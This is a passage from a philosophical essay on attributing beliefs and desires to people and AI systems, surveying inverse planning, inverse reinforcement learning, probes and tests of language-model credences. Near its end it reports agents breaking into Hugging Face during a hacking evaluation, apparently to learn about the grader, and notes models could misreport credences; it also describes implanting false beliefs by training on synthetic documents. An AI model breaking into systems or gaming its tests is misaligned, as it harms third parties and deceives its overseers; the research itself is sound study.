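In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people make inferences like these. Sixteen volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched short animations in which a triangle, representing a hungry person, moved around a building. There were three kinds of food truck (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots, one of them hidden from where the triangle usually started. After each animation, the volunteers rated how much the person liked each truck and what he had believed at the start about the hidden spot.

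In one animation, a character walks past a Korean food truck, goes round a building, sees a Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had gone round the building expecting to find a Mexican truck, though there was none in the scene.

The researchers compared the viewers' average ratings with the predictions of an inverse planning model. In the model, the person sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes's rule and then plans a route, with a small cost for each step. They also tried three simpler models. The figures below are correlations over 73 animations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

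| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The person always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules of thumb about movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The viewers' judgements about beliefs were harder to predict because they varied in more complicated ways. Their judgements about desires depended almost entirely on the general course of the walk, such as whether the walker looked behind the building and then came back, but their judgements about beliefs also changed with small differences in the layout. This makes sense, since the length of a detour bears on how confident someone must have been, as it did for Ramsey's traveller. Within each general type of walk, the model's predictions about beliefs also varied about three times as much as those about desires.

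The rules of thumb matched the viewers' judgements about beliefs as well as inverse planning did. They had an advantage, because the researchers fitted ten weights to the ratings. The rules' predictions also mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. But this experiment's belief ratings alone don't show that people think in terms of plans.

A further experiment is better evidence. 176 people saw only the route a person took, and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case he looks north, goes west, then returns to the north and eats there. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan cart was in the west but closed, and the Colombian cart was in the east. The predictions of inverse planning correlated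 with such judgements at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the rules of thumb.

These experiments support the view that people ascribe beliefs by assuming that others are roughly rational. They can't show what believing is, or even that the ascriptions are correct. The hungry student represented by the triangle was fictional, so the researchers measured how well the model agreed with the viewers, not how accurately either inferred a real person's beliefs. They also left out five animations in which the triangle's route made no sense for a rational agent. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when they walk to get food but badly in many other settings, and that observers may still assume people are rational when they aren't.

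### From behaviour to goals

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most of some numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the actions. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on it in 2000. An engineer might use it to work out what good drivers are trying to achieve, so that a car could pursue the same goals on roads where no driver had shown it what to do. Researchers who use the method usually assume that the person being observed knows how the environment works, so they assume her beliefs and infer only her goals.

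Even if she acts perfectly, her actions fit more than one set of goals. If nothing mattered to her, every action would be as good as every other, so a reward of zero everywhere fits anything she does. The early programs dealt with this by choosing the reward under which her behaviour was better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Watching her in enough different environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity, but only if she always does what best serves her goals.

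Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They imagined an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to divide this behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

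They then defined an opposite planner, $-p$, which does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If a planner and a reward together fit the policy, the opposite planner with the opposite reward fits it too. A grandmaster who wins every game may want to win and choose the best moves for winning, or she may want to lose and always choose the worst moves for losing. Her moves would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

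When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Reversing both adds only a few characters to the program, so the two explanations of the grandmaster are about equally simple. This depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses one of the explanations as a single symbol, but they argued that it holds in any reasonable language.

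Other explanations do even better on this measure, although nobody would accept them. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows her policy. Another is that she wants only to do exactly what she does. No explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy from them, and these two explanations are barely more complicated than the policy. A sensible explanation also has to include which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjectured, but did not prove, that it is more complicated than these two.

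The result applies to beliefs as well as to goals. A woman who takes an umbrella on a cloudy day may want to stay dry and know that umbrellas keep people dry, or she may want to get soaked and believe that umbrellas make people wet. Taking the umbrella is rational in both cases.

### What it costs to get an answer

An observer can recover an answer by assuming that people are roughly rational, which in the choice rule means that $\beta$ is above zero. The observer then concludes that the grandmaster wants to win. An interpretationist may see no drawback in this assumption, because someone who reliably defeats a supposed aim doesn't have that aim. But an observer who assumes that people's errors are random will mistake systematic errors for desires.

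Suppose the student loves Mexican food and is almost sure that the truck is behind the building but, lost in thought, goes to the Korean truck out of habit. With $\beta$ at 1, the model gives him a 0.17 chance of doing this on any one day, and less than a 1 in 7,000 chance of doing it five days running. If he does, the observer will conclude that he doesn't much like Mexican food, or doesn't expect to find it. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Owain Evans and colleagues with showing in 2015 that repeated mistakes can mislead these models. Evans's group built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and inferred them along with the preferences. This works only for the biases someone has chosen to include. An observer who doesn't count habit as a bias may conclude that the student enjoys his routine.

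To rule out that the woman thinks umbrellas make people wet, an observer needs a different assumption, that beliefs follow the evidence. If hers did, she would have noticed by now that she stays dry under an umbrella. Baker's model includes this assumption, since the person in it always registers what he can see and updates his beliefs correctly. An observer who relies on it will miss delusions and other beliefs that people keep despite what they see.

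Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. If behaviour alone can't settle these questions, people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Programmers could try to write these assumptions down, but judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about the same choice after hearing an argument. The beliefs and desires an observer infers would therefore depend partly on who the observer was.

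Looking inside the agent may also help to identify its beliefs. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his manner, that she will probably lose. So the same call could come from opposite beliefs. If Alice were a computer program, an investigator could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the estimate is high or low.

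The investigator would have to know that the number represents Alice's chance of winning. They couldn't rely on a variable's name to tell them, because a programmer can choose any name and nothing in a brain is labelled. This approach also looks beyond behaviour, as representationalists have always said we must to find out what someone believes.

### Recovering a model of the world

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an observer knows how the environment works and tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered the reverse problem of what an observer can learn about the environment if they can set the agent any goal and watch what it does.

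Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action in one state leads to another never changes. The agent itself never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If all this is true and $n$ is more than 1, an observer can work out from the agent's policy the probability $p$ that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

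$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method resembles betting. Suppose that pressing a lever turns on a green light with probability 0.3. The observer tells the agent to press it 100 times and get either at most $k$ green lights or more than $k$. At the start, the agent must move left if it is aiming for at most $k$ and right if it is aiming for more. The chance of more than 29 green lights is 0.54, and the chance of at most 30 is 0.55. A perfect agent will therefore go right when $k$ is 29 and left when $k$ is 30. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.3.

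Such a goal has 201 steps, because each press counts as two and the opening move as one. For an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.05. If the light came on only 1% of the time, the error could be about 0.01, as large as the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned about rare events. The researchers also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is perfect only at goals for its next step.

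An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions used trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. A version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and it did better with agents that could handle longer goals.

The observer recovers a fact about the environment, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent believes or knows it. Their theorem shows that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Savage's theorem, by contrast, gives the credences that fit an agent's choices, whether or not those credences are accurate. An observer might be able to find credences and utilities to fit even an agent that acted at random, but the new theorem wouldn't apply to such an agent because it wouldn't be competent enough.

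They also describe a variant that comes closer to measuring belief. The observer assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, which may be wrong, rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, so the variant can help show what an agent believes but not whether it believes anything. Both versions also require the agent to pursue the goals it is given. If it cared about turning left and the observer didn't know, the observer could infer little about the light from its opening move.

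### Agents that act at random or can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. These agents must have a $\delta$ below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to aim for the lower or the higher range of green lights would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, without knowing anything about the lever. For the agent with a $\delta$ of 0.1, the limit on the error with 100 presses rises from about 0.05 to about 0.07.

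He also showed that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't act at random. The observer can offer it a choice between getting a green light on one press and getting no green light on several presses in a row. If the probability of a green light is 0.3, a perfect agent will prefer three dark presses (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) to one green light, but it will prefer one green light to four dark presses (probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). These two choices show that the probability of a green light is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

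Cifuentes then removed the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, a result he found somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the goals concern the real states, not what the agent sees, and because there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its opening move, the agent can wander at random until it has pressed the lever often enough by accident, and it may reach its goal without ever knowing that it has. It only has to get the opening move right, and to do that it must know how likely the light is.

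The agent couldn't have learned this from anything it saw, so the knowledge would have to come from somewhere else, such as training that rewarded it for succeeding. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it could achieve them perfectly without this knowledge. Such goals seem a better test of what an agent has learned about its surroundings for itself, and Cifuentes left open how much an observer could recover from them.

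### One record of behaviour, two models

Knowing what an agent expects in familiar conditions may not tell an observer what it will do when conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved how much an observer can predict in such cases. They started from Dennett's idea that people predict other systems by ascribing beliefs and goals to them. They defined an AI's beliefs as the probabilities that follow from a causal model representing how it makes decisions, whatever its actual inner workings. They assumed that the AI always chooses what is best according to that model, and that the model is right about the results of each decision in the conditions where people have observed the AI.

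In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for two of the five types and treatment B for three, so the AI recommends B. Now doctors want to use it for patients who take another drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two models agree exactly about what happens without this drug, but disagree about its effect:

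| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, on both models | 2 of 5 types | 3 of 5 types |
| With the drug, on one model | 1 of 5 types | 4 of 5 types |
| With the drug, on the other model | 4 of 5 types | 2 of 5 types |

An AI with the first of these models will keep recommending B, while one with the second will switch to A, but their behaviour so far does not distinguish them.

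Bellot and colleagues worked out when an observer can still rule out a decision. In a simple case like this, the observer knows how well each treatment works for patients whose blood pressure was already good, but not for everyone else. The observer can rule out A only if B would do better even on the worst assumption about B and the best assumption about A. Here B is sure to work for only two of the five types, while A might work for four, so the observer can't rule A out. But suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure. Suppose also that on B, 80% of all patients both had good blood pressure and recovered, compared with 20% on A. With the drug, B would work for at least 80% and A for at most 20% + 10% = 30%, so the AI would be certain to avoid A.

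They also report that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful, since both judgements depend on what it thinks would have happened otherwise.

These limits are compatible with the earlier theorem. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities in one fixed environment, and they point out that those probabilities don't always determine which of two things causes the other. An observer could learn exactly how often each treatment works today and still not know what the AI expects from the new drug.

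A behaviourist can accept all this. On her view, the AI's beliefs include what it would do if patients took the drug, and the observer hasn't seen that yet. Once the doctors try the drug, the AI's recommendation will show which of the two models it has. The grandmaster is a harder case for her, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything the player would ever do and still has two explanations to choose from.

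## Ascribing beliefs to machines, 1979 to 2026

### What a thermostat believes

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that people could properly say a thermostat had beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what people know about its state. For example, a pensioner may find that an office computer has stopped her payments because it "thinks she's dead". She knows nothing about how it stores its records, so she would find it hard to say what she does know without the word "thinks".

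McCarthy credited a thermostat with at most three beliefs: that the room is too hot, too cold or all right. He didn't claim that anyone needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he wanted his theory to cover such easy cases for the same reason that mathematicians count zero and one as numbers. Someone with no sheep, or only one, has no need to count them, but arithmetic works better with both numbers in it. McCarthy also proposed testing a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once instead of defining each one separately. Roughly, the set passes if the beliefs come from observation and inference and, together with the machine's goals, explain what it does.

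John Searle called McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggeration about computers. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy replying with the list of three beliefs. Searle had made a more serious objection in a 1980 paper, arguing that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this fact refutes itself. In the same paper he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them.

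In *True Believers*, Dennett noted that the thermostat, with a different sensor and switch, could control the water level in a tank, so nothing about it makes its "beliefs" about heat rather than water. But suppose an engineer gives it several ways to measure temperature, a way to detect whether people are shivering, and the ability to take spoken instructions and order its own fuel. If she then connected it to a water tank, it would go wrong immediately. Dennett concluded that adding such abilities narrows what the device's beliefs can be about, and that there is no particular moment at which it begins to have real beliefs.

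This answers Searle's joke better than it answers his argument. It explains why it sounds silly to say that a thermostat believes "it's too hot in here", since a thermostat has so little to do with rooms, or with heat as people know it. But Searle would say that the richer device just has more symbols to match. A language model is a test of both views, because it is far more versatile than any thermostat but, in its simplest form, connects with the world only through text.

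### Assertions in plenty

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually train it further to give helpful answers. De Sousa and Davidson doubted that a dog could have specific beliefs because it has no sentences to tie them to. A language model can produce a sentence for almost any proposition, but an observer may doubt whether the sentence expresses a belief. The model might write "The bridge is safe" because people often write that in similar contexts, because answers like it earned approval in training, or because it worked this out from the engineer's figures.

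In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They gave the example of twenty questions, in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot might say it was thinking of a pencil. But if the user regenerates that reply, it might name a spoon, which fits the earlier answers equally well. The chatbot wrote as if it had one object in mind from the start, as a person playing honestly would, but there was no fact about which object it was.

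The same test can also count in favour of belief. If a user asks for the capital of France a hundred times and always gets Paris, the answer doesn't depend on chance. Shanahan and his colleagues used this kind of consistency to distinguish a falsehood a chatbot picked up in training from something it makes up on the spot. Their view also allows for information that belongs to the model rather than to any one character. To play someone who lies about France's capital, the model must avoid naming Paris, and it can do this reliably only if the right answer somehow affects what it writes.

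Shanahan has also argued that the word "believes" fits a bare language model poorly, because the model can't check what it writes against the world. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate when developers connect a model to tools, cameras or a robot's body.

A model's assertions may also differ from what it seems to expect. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024), Mondal and colleagues compared two ways of measuring which outcome a model treats as most likely. They asked it a multiple-choice question, and they also gave it a passage that stopped just before the outcome and checked which continuation it made most probable. In one scenario, the passage stated how common several mental illnesses were in a population and stopped just before a patient's diagnosis. The models generally answered the multiple-choice question correctly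 but rarely favoured the most common illness as the continuation.

This doesn't show that they expected a rare illness. A novelist who knows that most headaches are harmless may still give her hero a brain tumour because the plot needs one. A model trained on human writing tends to continue a passage as people would, and people write about some illnesses more than their frequency would suggest. Ramsey wouldn't have used text continuation to measure belief, because it isn't a bet on what is true. More recent tests have models make decisions that are good or bad depending on the facts.

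### Do decisions match stated probabilities?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

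If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill is its real credence, it should reflect everything the model has worked out about whether the patient is ill. An observer who knows the probability should then learn nothing more about this from the model's decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill, and 20 of these are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. Its decisions therefore contain information about who is ill that its stated probability leaves out. The usual measure of error is the average squared gap between the probability and the truth, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. Here it is 0.21 for an observer who relies on the stated probability and about 0.18 for one who also uses the decisions, a reduction of 13%.

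All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict version of this test. But knowing the decisions improved an observer's predictions by only 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and both settings of GPT-5, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models have information that shows in their actions but not in their reports. A more innocent explanation is that the reports are coarse. A model or a doctor that rounded both 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3 would also fail the test.

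Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability made a model more inclined to treat the patient as ill. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with a weaker version of this requirement, and only Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever violated it. They proved that if a model passes both tests, it behaves the same way as some roughly rational agent who really has the stated credences, however bad that agent thinks a wrong diagnosis would be.

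Savage's theorem does not determine an agent's credences, because the agent may value a prize differently on wet and dry days. Yamin and colleagues limit this freedom by assuming that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill, not on other details in the description. Without this assumption, an interpreter could explain any set of choices by attributing suitable desires. The assumption makes anything in the choices that carries information about the illness count as belief by definition. Yamin and colleagues also accept that a model that deliberately misreported its credences could pass their tests.

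The models did worse when the researchers tested whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability that a patient has diabetes should be the average of the probability if she exercises and the probability if she doesn't, weighted by how likely she is to exercise. The models' answers typically broke this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical program, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Strictly requiring credences to obey the laws of probability would rule out ascribing them to these models, and probably to most people.

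### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could explain everything a model said and did about a case. They gave each of nine models 500 cases on each of three very different subjects: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment would go. Each case came with 16 questions, of which three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision.

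Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. In the first version of one set, the model was told to act if the probability was above one third. The second version was a bet that won 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. In the third, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In all three versions, an agent who maximises expected utility will act at any credence above one third.

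Smolin and Wilder supposed that the model had a credence $z$ in each case, and that the chance $P$ of its acting was related to $z$ by

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that they estimated separately for each decision. If $\alpha$ is 1.39 and $\beta$ is 2, for example, a model with a credence of one third acts half the time. It acts 80% of the time at a credence of 0.5 and 20% of the time at a credence of 0.2. With a larger $\beta$, the change from inaction to action would be more abrupt.

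They then estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers about a new case and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, they correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when they trained their method on two subjects and tested it on the third, or left out one of the three ways of framing a decision. Letting each case have two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably help. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

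Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher credence to take a bet than to act on the same odds presented another way. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most capable model tested, showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to describe even the weaker models as having degrees of belief, since their answers vary with a common number, but that these models don't reliably translate this number into probabilities or decisions.

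A hospital's risk calculator would pass the simplest version of this test. It computes one score for kidney disease from a patient's details, and anyone who knows the score can predict every recommendation it makes. If that is enough for belief, the calculator has a belief, much as McCarthy's thermostat does. But the calculator only handles kidney disease, and Dennett could point out that models which behave the same way across subjects as different as kidney disease and werewolves leave an interpreter fewer alternatives. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

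Another part of their study is relevant to Shanahan's example of the twenty questions. They had a model reason about a single case five separate times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in its answers was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them. So one run of a model can come to expect something that another run doesn't, and "What does GPT-5.6 believe about this player?" may have no single answer.

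### Bets, mistakes and motives

An observer can learn more about a model's confidence from the size of its bet than from a yes-or-no answer. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models made predictions and staked a fictional currency on them. Their predictions were right about 99% of the time when they bet 40,000 coins or more, and much less reliable when the bets were tiny. Models were slightly more accurate overall when they could bet, but the difference could have been due to luck.

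A model can also act sensibly on bad estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models overestimated their chances of completing tasks but chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally, given those estimates. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports extreme overconfidence in a game where players couldn't see part of the position. The researchers asked a model for its beliefs about the hidden part separately from its move. Of 62 captures made with high stated confidence, only one rested on a correct belief. The effect was weaker in four other configurations. Dennett's rule is to ascribe to an agent the truths that its experience makes available. That rule would be little use for predicting such a player, but an observer who ascribed the false beliefs it stated might predict it quite well.

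In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. They might have been looking for the answers to the test, or for information about the program that would mark it. Both motives fit the break-in, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) favours the second. The agents could already produce the answers, and their written reasoning and messages showed that they expected the program to check how they had obtained them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept working together after they had found the answers, which they would have had no reason to do if they wanted only the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so an observer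 has to ascribe a false belief to the agents to make sense of what they did.

### Looking inside

Representationalists care about what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves. While a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the sentence is true. Early probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that the models were lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that in many of these cases the probes were better at judging close calls. If the models had known the truth and hidden it, we would expect the probes to be confidently right about a larger share of the questions, and they were not.

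The disagreement continues. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes errors that probes detect but a model's confidence does not reflect. However, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information from which someone could work out whether a sentence is true. This is not enough to show that the model has beliefs, because tree rings also contain information about past droughts, and trees have no beliefs about them.

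Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements for calling something inside a model a representation of belief:

- Accuracy: it generally marks as true the things that are true, at least on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
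- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing what it writes or does.

The requirement of coherence rules out many early probes. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that these probes could fail even on negations of the sentences they were trained on. The requirement of use rules out the tree, and explains why a blindsight patient's isolated visual information seems to fall short of belief.

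An experiment with the board game Othello shows how researchers can test whether a model uses a representation. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Using probes, they could determine from its activations which squares were occupied, and by which player. They then altered the activations to represent a different position, and the model's predictions changed to moves that would have been legal in that position. This is good evidence that the model uses an accurate representation of the board, but the representation can't meet the uniformity requirement because the model was trained only on Othello.

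In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether language models have both the inner representations and the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires seem to require. They found the evidence for representations stronger and the evidence about action inconclusive. They also answered several sceptical arguments, including the argument that a system that has encountered only text can't think about the world outside it. A historian knows the Battle of Hastings only through texts, but her beliefs about it are still about the battle. Her case isn't quite the same, since she has seen fields and horses, but it shows that we can think about a particular thing without having encountered it. The dispute is then about how much direct experience a thinker needs, and of what kind.

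In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers set researchers the goal of building a "thought logging" system. It would list as many as possible of an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time, based on a description of the AI system's internal processes and, where relevant, its surroundings. A better version might also give the reasons for each attitude or the mechanism responsible for it. Chalmers points out that we have nothing like this for humans, whose attitudes we infer piecemeal, mostly from behaviour.

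Such a log would be extremely useful to anyone who had to trust an AI system, but building it requires a theory of which inner processes count as believing something. Neither a probe's label nor a variable's name provides that theory. The log would also have to leave out tacit beliefs, which have no stored record of their own, and a model that can answer millions of questions may have a great many of them. The log could record what is active at the moment, and perhaps what the system would readily infer from it.

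### Taking the word literally

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write that a model is "70% confident" generally mean it literally. On their view, such statements describe the model's degrees of belief, or credences, and are true or false. They think it at least plausible that models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do, they add, most of the figures in the scientific literature could be wrong, because the methods used may not measure credences.

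The tests of 2026 partly answer this worry. For the best models, stated probabilities, bets and diagnoses lead to nearly the same number. This agreement makes it unlikely that each method is just producing its own artefact, but it can't show that the number is a degree of belief.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel uses "superficialism" for views like his own. On these views, the structure of a person's brain matters only because it supports the dispositions that make up her beliefs. Suppose scientists found that some of our friends acted, felt and reasoned as we do but had quite different inner workings. We would want a word for what we had in common with them, and he thinks "belief" is that word.

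Some of the dispositions on his list involve conscious experience, so a machine without any would be at best an in-between case of belief. He introduces the term "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour, so that the question of consciousness can be left open. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably says so, relies on this where relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and keeps to it until given evidence against it. A nursing robot might believe* that the pills are in the second drawer, go there after someone has moved them, and ask who took them.

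In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave iron's atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. He concluded that models of that time had beliefs* about widely known facts, such as the capital of France, but often not about less familiar ones. Newer models may have more of them, since Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rises with capability. Schwitzgebel expects people to find the asterisk hard to pronounce and eventually just say that robots believe things. Chalmers has proposed a similar term, "quasi-belief", for states that explain behaviour as beliefs do, whether or not they are real beliefs.

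Schwitzgebel argues on practical grounds that people ascribe beliefs because they care about what others will do, feel and infer, not how their brains are built. But someone deciding whether to let a robot give out medicine also cares about how it would act in untested situations. Two systems with the same record so far can expect different things from a new drug, and looking inside may be the only safe way to tell which is which. He can reply that the difference still lies in what the two would do, and that their inner structure is only evidence of it. If so, his view is compatible with research on inner representations, but it implies that such research could not show a difference in belief between two systems with all the same dispositions.

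### How deeply a model holds a false fact

Experimenters can give a language model something like a false belief and then study how firmly the model holds it, which is hard to do with a person. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues tried several ways of implanting false facts and measured how deeply the models held them. The best method was to have one model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, and then train another model on them.

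They counted a fact as deeply held if the model used it in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it, and kept asserting it when challenged or when reviewing its own answer. Probes also had to show that the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for things it had learned in the ordinary way. Putting the fact in the prompt didn't achieve this, and neither did directly editing the part of the model that seemed to store the true one. Training on documents often did, but facts that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

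The first condition is good evidence of belief, because it separates using a fact from repeating it. It matches the idea of a stock of premisses, which Price took from Ramsey. The second is more ambiguous. A person who believes something on good grounds won't drop it just because someone says "Are you sure?", but she should drop it if she finds that her sources were forged. If belief has to respond to evidence, as Flores proposed, a model that kept a false claim whatever anyone showed it would look less like a believer. So a challenge tests belief only if we know whether it gives the model a reason to change its mind.

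Training works differently from evidence. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate the documents, it judged many of them very probably machine-written, yet training on them still changed what it believed. The chimpanzees that learned what had made the rattle stopped relying on it. The model's judgement of the documents didn't prevent them from changing its beliefs, perhaps because training adjusts a model's inner connections directly, without first taking that judgement into account. After training, the models also rated documents about their own false facts as more realistic than the original model had.

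*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether a model can adopt a false fact for the length of a conversation. The researchers trained a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that it would learn to treat any fact placed there as true. This worked better than telling an ordinary model the fact, but the model gave in when a user argued with it over several turns, and it resisted less well than 25 models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

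Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance fits this result. A fact in the prompt is like a premise that a lawyer accepts during a trial, and a fact from training is closer to what she believes whether she likes it or not. But Cohen counts the lawyer's belief as a belief because it would feel true to her, and resistance to argument, however strong, cannot show that a fact would feel true.

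### Can a model report its own states?

People are often wrong about why they do things. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and mostly preferred the pair on the right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Language models make similar mistakes. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

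Other reports do seem to draw on something inside the model. In "Looking Inward" (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in various situations. It predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had been relying only on such records, it should have had no advantage. But the first model succeeded only at simple tasks.

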